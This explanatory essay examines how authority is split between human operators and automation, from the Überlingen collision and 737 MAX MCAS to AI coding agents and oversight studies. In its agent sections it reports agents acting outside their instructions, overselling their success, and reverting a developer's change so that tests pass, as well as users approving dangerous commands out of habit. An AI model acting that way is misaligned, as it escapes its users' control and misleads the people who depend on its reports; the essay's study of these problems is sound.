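| 33 | The Tupolev copilot points out the advisory; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
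| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | The system advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had descended by about 1,110 feet, so if either had stayed level while the other flew as it did, they would have passed that far apart. The Tupolev was following the controller's plan, which would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed at its altitude. The Boeing was following the system's plan, which would have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed.

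A rule giving humans the final say would not have settled the matter, because the humans disagreed. The Tupolev copilot twice questioned the descent, but he had no official role on this flight and nobody took up his objection. The pilot in command wasn't simply breaking a rule, because his airline's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

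The controller was in effect the third person, and he had poor information. His colleague had gone to rest, so he was working at two stations and paying more attention to a late arrival at another airport. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, and he didn't know that this had removed a visual warning of converging aircraft. He also didn't know what the collision-avoidance system had advised. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, when it was on their left.

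A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen 128 seconds before the collision, but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone. With a working line, he might have prevented the accident before the system advised anyone. The accident shows that the Zurich controller was badly placed to overrule the system half a minute before the impact, not that controllers are poor judges of traffic.

### Why pilots follow the system over the controller

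Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow such an advisory whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. International rules now match these recommendations. The crew follow the advisory and tell the controller, who then does not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew report that the danger is over.

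The rule's main advantage is coordination, because a crew told to descend can count on the other crew having been told not to. The case for the rule therefore doesn't depend on the system's advice being better than the controller's. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory removes the protection for both crews. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators as saying that, under the system's philosophy, the only procedure after an advisory is to follow it.

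Investigators knew of the problem before the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), which was in preparation when the collision happened, describes five events in which an inadequate response to an advisory reduced safety and two in which an accurate response greatly improved it. In one of the five, a controller gave an instruction opposite to the advisory. These are chosen examples, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how often crews comply.

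How often crews comply is especially important because the system protects pairs of aircraft. If each crew follows its advisory 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will follow in 81% of encounters, only one will in 18%, and neither will in 1%. Some of these failures are harmless, since a crew that stays level leaves the other room to manoeuvre. A useful compliance rate would therefore count late, missing and wrong-direction responses separately. It would also exclude advisories that only tell a crew to continue what they are doing, because a crew can comply with those without noticing them.

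Inagaki wrote in 2003 that the system occasionally gave unnecessary advisories, and that pilots might disregard one if they were certain it was wrong. But they are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, which is very little time to become certain. The Tupolev crew had spent more than a minute and a half trying to locate the other aircraft, and in the last half minute their navigator still thought it would pass beneath them.

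### The 737 MAX: when the machine is wrong

The rule for collision avoidance assumes that the system's information is roughly correct, which was not the case on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS function moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

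According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the sensor on a Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high because of a faulty calibration. After the aircraft left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times with the electric trim switches on his control column, but each time MCAS started again a few seconds after he released them. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. This was the mutual pre-emption described earlier, in which each party can repeatedly take control back from the other.

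The pilots could have ended the exchange by switching off the electric trim. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit reportedly helped them find the solution. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the crew on the second flight had to diagnose the problem while the same bad sensor was causing several other warnings.

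In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Pilots had by then received instructions on how to respond, and the crew did switch off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. Flight data indicate that the electric trim later came back on and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

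These crashes are a strong reason not to give automation repeated control based on one sensor, but they don't rule out letting it act without the operator's approval. The revised MCAS still acts without approval, but it compares both sensors, stays inactive if they disagree, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down further than pilots can correct with the column.

### When should a machine act instead of warning?

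In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that a machine may have to take control even in a system designed around its human operator. Their first example is a driver who hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The computer in the driver's car can sound a warning or brake by itself.

The computer first has to recognise the danger, with probability *d*, and then that the driver isn't braking, with probability *n*. A warning helps only if the driver responds properly, with probability *r*. If the computer makes these two judgements independently, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

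warning: *d* × *n* × *r*

automatic braking: *d* × *n*

Since *r* can't be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. With invented values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, a warning would prevent 65% of these accidents and automatic braking 93%.

The computer may also detect danger where there is none. If *f* is the probability of this mistake, the computer intervenes needlessly with probability *f* × *n* in a safe situation where the driver isn't braking. This probability is the same for both designs, but a false warning annoys the driver and may lead to distrust, while needless hard braking may cause a rear-end collision.

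Inagaki and Sheridan don't put numbers on this trade-off, which depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. Suppose that in 10,000 occasions when the driver isn't braking, only one is dangerous, and *f* is 1%. On average, automatic braking will prevent 0.28 more accidents than a warning, but it will also brake needlessly about 98 times, or roughly 350 times for each additional accident prevented. To reduce that ratio to one, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 35,000. Automatic braking can be clearly worthwhile, but only if its false-alarm rate is very low.

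Another advantage of automatic braking is that the computer can wait longer for more information, which can reduce false alarms. A warning has to come earlier to give the driver time to react.

The calculation also assumes that the computer recognises danger equally well whether or not the driver has reacted. But people and machines often make the same mistakes, as the evidence on tiebreakers suggested. Heavy rain, for example, may hide the car in front from both the driver and the sensors.

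In the second example, a driver is about to change lanes although a faster car is approaching from behind, so the computer would have to prevent an action. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. *Soft protection* only makes the wheel stiffer, so the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. The following figures are also invented. If the computer notices the driver's intention 90% of the time and recognises the danger 95% of the time, hard protection would prevent about 86% of the accidents. Soft protection would prevent about 68% if 80% of drivers gave way to the stiffer wheel, and a warning would prevent about 51% if 60% obeyed it.

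Hard protection again prevents the most accidents, but if the computer wrongly judges a lane change to be unsafe, the driver can't make it. Inagaki and Sheridan think such mistakes are difficult to avoid, partly because drivers disagree about what is safe, so one alarm threshold can't suit them all. The computer also has to infer the driver's intention early, for example from glances in the side mirror. Mistakes about intention matter less with either form of protection than with a warning, because a driver who isn't trying to turn the wheel may never feel the resistance.

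Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested both examples in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing something they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid something they want to do. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore favour designs that let the driver take back control, as soft protection does.

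Automation can also act on its own without going against what the operator wants. Near Cali in Colombia in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have retracted them, because hardly any pilot would want maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time. Retracting them would have helped carry out the pilots' latest decision, which was to climb.

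### Who may change the arrangement?

If authority is to move during a task, someone has to decide when. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three ways of arranging this:

| Mode | Who can change the machine's level of autonomy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Only the machine | The operator can't take over when the machine seems to be wrong |
| Adjustable | Only the operator | The operator may react too late or make things worse |
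| Mixed-initiative | Either | Someone still has to settle disagreements about the change |

(Inagaki uses "adaptive automation" more broadly, for any system that reallocates tasks according to the situation, whoever starts the change.)

Adaptive control can respond faster than a person, and its designers can specify its behaviour well for situations they have identified. MCAS shows what can happen outside those situations. Adjustable control keeps the operator in charge, but depends on the operator noticing that a change is needed. Inagaki describes laboratory experiments with mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to use automation. In others, having this choice helped less if the workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use.

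The best arrangement also depends on the aim. In a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared a computer that needed the operator's approval, one that gave the operator a limited time to veto, and one that acted and then informed the operator. The computer with the time-limited veto completed the procedure fastest on average, but the one that acted first caused the least mental workload.

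Tessier and Dehais consider mixed initiative the most promising mode if designers tune it properly, but it doesn't by itself determine who has the final say. They note that one such system lets people and machines compare their decisions and detect disagreements, although its designers don't say who has priority. Another gives each task to whichever party has the better record. This doesn't guarantee success, because an average record covers very different situations, and an autopilot that flies better than its crew on most days may still be wrong about a sensor on a given day.

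Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, propose that the software first look for a plan that avoids having to decide who has the final say. When an operator takes over a robot's steering, as in the earlier example, the robot's new plan must keep the existing goals and everyone's existing rights, and accept any operator action the robot can't change. The plan may include sending the operator information. This is sensible when another plan exists. At Überlingen there were two good plans, and the difficulty was getting both crews to follow the same one.

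A system that shifts authority between operator and automation with every small change in the situation may also make its operator worse at the task. Scallen, Hancock and Duley had people do a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

### Can the lower risk decide?

Wen and Khan propose a risk-based model for resolving conflicts between people and AI in process plants. Deciding by risk means comparing what could go wrong under each party's action and choosing the less dangerous action, regardless of who proposed it.

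Suppose a sensor shows that a tank is about to overflow, and the automatic controller is set to close the valve that fills it. The operator thinks the sensor is faulty and wants to leave the valve open. Using invented numbers, let an overflow cause a loss of 100 and a needless stop a loss of 5. If *q* is the probability that the tank really is about to overflow, leaving the valve open has an expected loss of 100*q*, and closing it has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − *q*). Closing the valve is better whenever *q* is above about 4.8%.

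This method has an advantage over a fixed rule because it takes account of how serious each mistake would be. Even an operator who is 90% sure that the sensor is faulty should close the valve. But the method needs a value for *q*, which the operator and controller disagree about. If the controller's estimate is 95% and the operator's is 2%, the method can give opposite decisions even when applied correctly, so whoever supplies the estimate has the final say.

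The risk estimate is least trustworthy when it relies on the same data that caused the mistake. On the Lion Air aircraft, a calculation based on the faulty sensor would have shown a high risk of a stall, and the method would have given MCAS priority over the pilots. An independent measurement would make the estimate more useful. Where none is available, designers can at least make sure that a doubtful estimate leads to an action that is safe whether the estimate is right or wrong, such as closing the valve. Aircraft often have no such option, since pushing the nose down can be fatal near the ground, and so can failing to do so in a real stall.

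### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

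These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety legislation, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it adds AI rules to that legislation. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes AI that assists a person from *human-AI teaming*, and divides teaming into two kinds. In *cooperation*, the AI helps the person reach the person's own goal under a fixed division of tasks, and the person keeps full authority.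 In *collaboration*, the two work towards a shared goal and can change the division of tasks as they go, and the person keeps only partial authority. The distinction is useful, but crews need a specific rule for each task before they can apply "partial authority". In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Road traffic law has traditionally been stricter. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". They point out that, taken literally, this would rule out automatic braking, although later amendments allow for automated driving.

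### Is a right to override usable?

A right to override automation helps only if the operator can tell when the automation needs overriding. Inagaki gives the example of adaptive cruise control that is following car A when car C cuts in between. If the driver thinks the system has detected car C and will slow down, the driver won't brake. But if the system is still following car A, the driver may collide with car C. The driver could override the system immediately by pressing the brake pedal, but sees no reason to. A display that shows which car the system is following would help this driver more than a stronger legal right to override.

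Time can run out even when the operator has the right information. A pilot who wants to overrule a computer's decision close to V1 has only a second or two to make the original decision and judge the computer's. Inagaki considered helping the pilot with a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which the pilot would still have to interpret. In experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between pilot and computer.

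An override also has to work in the conditions where people need it. The Ethiopian crew knew what to switch off, but couldn't move the manual trim wheel that was supposed to replace it. Tests should therefore cover the worst speed, load and confusion an operator might face, and include operators who don't know in advance what will fail.

If a test shows that operators can't override a system in time, keeping them formally in charge mainly determines who gets blamed. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to hold people responsible for an accident they had no time to prevent, just because they had full authority. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports that Pritchett sees a similar problem in US aviation rules, which she thinks leave a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility. If a machine has the final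 say in the last two seconds, its designers should be responsible for what it does in that time.

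## What changes when the aid is an AI agent that carries out long tasks?

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out many steps by itself towards a goal a person sets. For example, a programmer might ask one to make a website load faster. The agent then reads files, changes code and runs tests, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people use agents most.

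Unlike an autopilot, an agent receives its instructions in ordinary language, which always leaves something out. An operator who asks it to "make the website load faster" hasn't said whether it may shrink the photographs or drop support for old phones. An agent also has no fixed list of modes that a designer could search for surprises in advance, as Rushby did with the MD-88, because every new instruction can lead to a new sequence of steps.

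An advisory leaves the next step to the operator, but an agent takes many steps between checks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a language model classified the decisions. With so many of the decisions about method left to the agent, a user may discover only after the work is finished that it was done in a way they would not have chosen.

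Agents can also work faster than people can follow. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem with rescue drones. A snapshot of the situation can be out of date within seconds, before a person has understood it. The person may then plan from old data, or intervene after the machine has already acted. A right to stop the system, which EU law will require for high-risk uses, doesn't help once the machine has acted. The paper's drone interface therefore activates a button only while its action is still possible. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) still lists the difference in pace as an open problem.

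### Undoing each other's work

Suppose a developer and an agent are working on the same online shop, where the payment page times out if a bank doesn't respond within 30 seconds. The developer has told the agent to keep all the automated tests passing, and then learns that one bank needs more than 30 seconds.

1. The developer changes the limit from 30 to 60 seconds.
2. The agent runs the tests. One of them expects 30 and fails, so the agent changes the limit back.
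3. The developer tries a payment, which fails after 30 seconds. She assumes that she forgot to save her change, and enters 60 again.
4. The agent runs the tests again and restores 30.

This is another case of mutual pre-emption. Each reversal is also a hidden transition for the developer, who believes the limit is 60. If the agent tests every 20 seconds and she takes two minutes to notice the problem, her setting is in force for at most a sixth of the time, and the agent prevails because it is faster rather than better informed.

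A program could detect this by recording who changed each setting and its old and new values. After the third step, the developer and agent have taken turns changing the limit from 30 to 60, back to 30 and to 60 again. Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose detecting such cycles and breaking them by restricting the machine's autonomy until a person restores it. In their example, reflections from a river disturb a drone's sensors and trigger an emergency landing. The operator orders the drone to climb, but the landing begins again as soon as the automation resumes. The researchers present their proposal as a simple solution and report no test of it.

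The method would miss an agent that left the 60 alone but set a 30-second limit in another file. Pausing the agent also lets the person's last change stand, even if it was a mistake. If the developer had pasted a password into a public file and the agent kept removing it, a pause would leave the password there. The agent should therefore stop and also explain why it made its change. In the shop, the explanation would show the developer that the test is out of date and that neither of them needs to give way.

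### What do people and agents disagree about?

Simultaneous edits can cause a conflict even when the instruction was clear. Often, though, the conflict is about the instruction.

The agent may misunderstand what the person meant. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. The researchers inspected the 50 sessions rated least successful and found that one of the most common problems was work unrelated to the request.

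The operator and the agent may also disagree about the scope of a task. Someone who asks an agent to repair one broken link may be pleased if it repairs three others, but not if it rewrites the page. Developers reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside their instructions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes cases from the company's own work.

People and agents can also disagree about when a task is finished. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a Microsoft Research agent on web puzzles that display a password when solved. The agent didn't stop until it had the password. Most tasks have no such signal, so the agent has to judge when to stop. In a later trial with people, it returned five of six recipes, and the participant decided that five were probably enough, though another user might have considered the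 task unfinished.

An agent may also claim more than it has achieved. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the published sessions.

### How often do users step in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
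|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than supervising it less. They stop approving each step, let the agent work, and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones.

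Both readings are possible, partly because turns differ in length. The company's other study found that a message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users resemble those experts and newer users resemble the novices, experienced users interrupt about once in 130 actions and newer users about once in 100. The comparison is rough, because one study measures time with the product and the other measures knowledge of the task. But it suggests that the rise in interruptions per turn could come entirely from longer turns.

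The experienced users may also be a different kind of people from the new users. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it before they reached that many.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than conflict. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups.

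The published sessions are an independent check, since about 69% of them also come from Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. Users also objected after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Together, interruptions and objections followed about half of all messages to Claude Code. This share was about the same whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or none of it.

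How alarming that is depends on what counts as an objection. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which also classifies users' reactions, counts it as a correction when a user asks a question that expresses doubt about the agent's choice, but not when the user supplies information that the agent could not have had. Under such a rule, many objections will be small adjustments. However, users did discard a good deal of work, as only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version that users saved to the project.

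The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In the published sessions, it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The sources may define asking differently, since Anthropic's count includes stops to offer a choice of approaches or request a password. The users also differ, because people who publish their sessions are early adopters.

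### When approval becomes a habit

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three requests in 100 were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they were evidently willing to disagree when they had something substantial to judge.

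The company also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The fastest clickers may also have been the ones who reached 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect of habit. Still, even by the early figure, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Asking less often might help users stay attentive, but it would not by itself make approval a reliable safeguard.

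### Planning first, then asking

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, browses the web, writes code and handles files. If a request is unclear, it asks a question. It then shows a plan in ordinary language that the user can edit, and starts only when the user accepts it. Reviewing the plan can reveal a disagreement about the method even when the goal is clear. For example, a user who wants a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one, and can correct a plan that starts with Amazon.

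During the task, the agent asks for help only if its other attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this rule by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is justified. The system always requests approval for some actions, such as uploading a file, and never for others, such as scrolling. For the rest, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether approval is needed.

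The screen shows a preview of what the agent is about to do in the browser, and the user can take over at any time. Users who take over have to tell the agent what they changed. If they forget, the agent may continue on outdated assumptions, as Ressac's crew did when the helicopter changed phase.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with a simulated user, a language model that answered the agent's questions and commented on its plans. On 162 research questions, the agent alone completed 30.3%. With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

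The gain is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the questions, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, and sometimes gave away the answer by mistake. Real users rarely have a written solution to the task, though they can step in without waiting for a question.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They had it order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices, all at the same time. They often edited the plan beforehand to include their own preferences. Most also changed it while the agent was working, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea" of what to do. Users evidently still need to revise a plan during the task, even if it was good at the start.

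The participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get all the questions at once. These are the opinions of a few people who already knew similar tools, and the study didn't measure whether the features prevented errors.

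### When do teams let an AI act for them?

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, which chose their AI teammates from 16 agents. In one part of the game, any human or AI player could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and shut all its members out of the question. A team could silence its AI for the rest of the game, but had to decide before hearing the next question or the AI's answer to it.

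The researchers recorded 387 of these decisions and estimated what would have happened otherwise. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them on. These teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

Their timing was poor, however. Only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Teams usually waited until the AI had lost them points. Those that acted too early were, on average, 9.8 questions early in a 20-question game, so they went without the AI's help for about half the game.

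The paper also states that teams silenced their AIs 3.4 questions too early on average, which doesn't fit the other figures. If 18% of decisions were early by 9.8 questions and none of the rest were early, the average could be at most 1.8 questions early. The safer conclusion is therefore that teams decided late more often than early, rather than that they gave up on AI too soon overall.

In the other part of the game, teams answered first, then saw answers from two AIs and decided whether to adopt one. Over 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. This is a much better result than Berger and colleagues found with ordinary advice, probably because the teams had no answer or little confidence in about half the cases, and so had little reason to stick with their own answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team passed over the correct alternative 64.5% of the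 time.

Quiz players tended to withdraw their trust in an AI too late, even though they learned within seconds whether it was right. A programmer may not discover an agent's mistake for weeks. But a programmer can restrict an agent to certain tasks, while the quiz teams could only silence their AI completely. Gor and colleagues recommend finer control, for example by topic or difficulty.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

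A question costs the user some time, *c*. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misunderstood, *q* the probability that the question brings this to light, and *L* the time that an early correction would save. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a 40-minute task, and a question that takes one minute to answer would reveal the misunderstanding 90% of the time. Asking at the start saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6 minutes on average, well over the minute it takes. With only ten minutes of work left, the same question saves 0.9 minutes, so the agent may as well finish. This favours joint planning, which puts most of the questions at the start, when they save the most time.

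If habit makes users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were, *q* falls to about 0.14, and even the question at the start saves less than 0.6 minutes. Habit may have less effect on a question that offers a choice than on a request for permission, because the user can't answer it with a reflexive yes. Users' different responses to plans and to single commands suggest this, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of question directly.

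Asking the user also helps only if the user knows the answer. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Asking a novice to choose between two databases doesn't help if they don't know how to choose, though they may know exactly what the finished program should do.

For irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, *L* can be far larger than the time the task takes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its general programming interface are irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, with ten actions per message, a user who had to approve only irreversible actions would approve one every 12 or 13 messages. The user could read each of these requests carefully, provided that the system recognises which actions are irreversible.

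For everything else, designers can reduce the work needed to correct a mistake that is caught late. Four of the 12 participants in the Microsoft study wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and run the task again from there. This would keep the work done before the mistake.

But late correction works only if somebody eventually finds the mistake. In the published programming sessions, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The code kept from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line, according to an automatic scan. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users who kept more of the agent's work did not get safer code.
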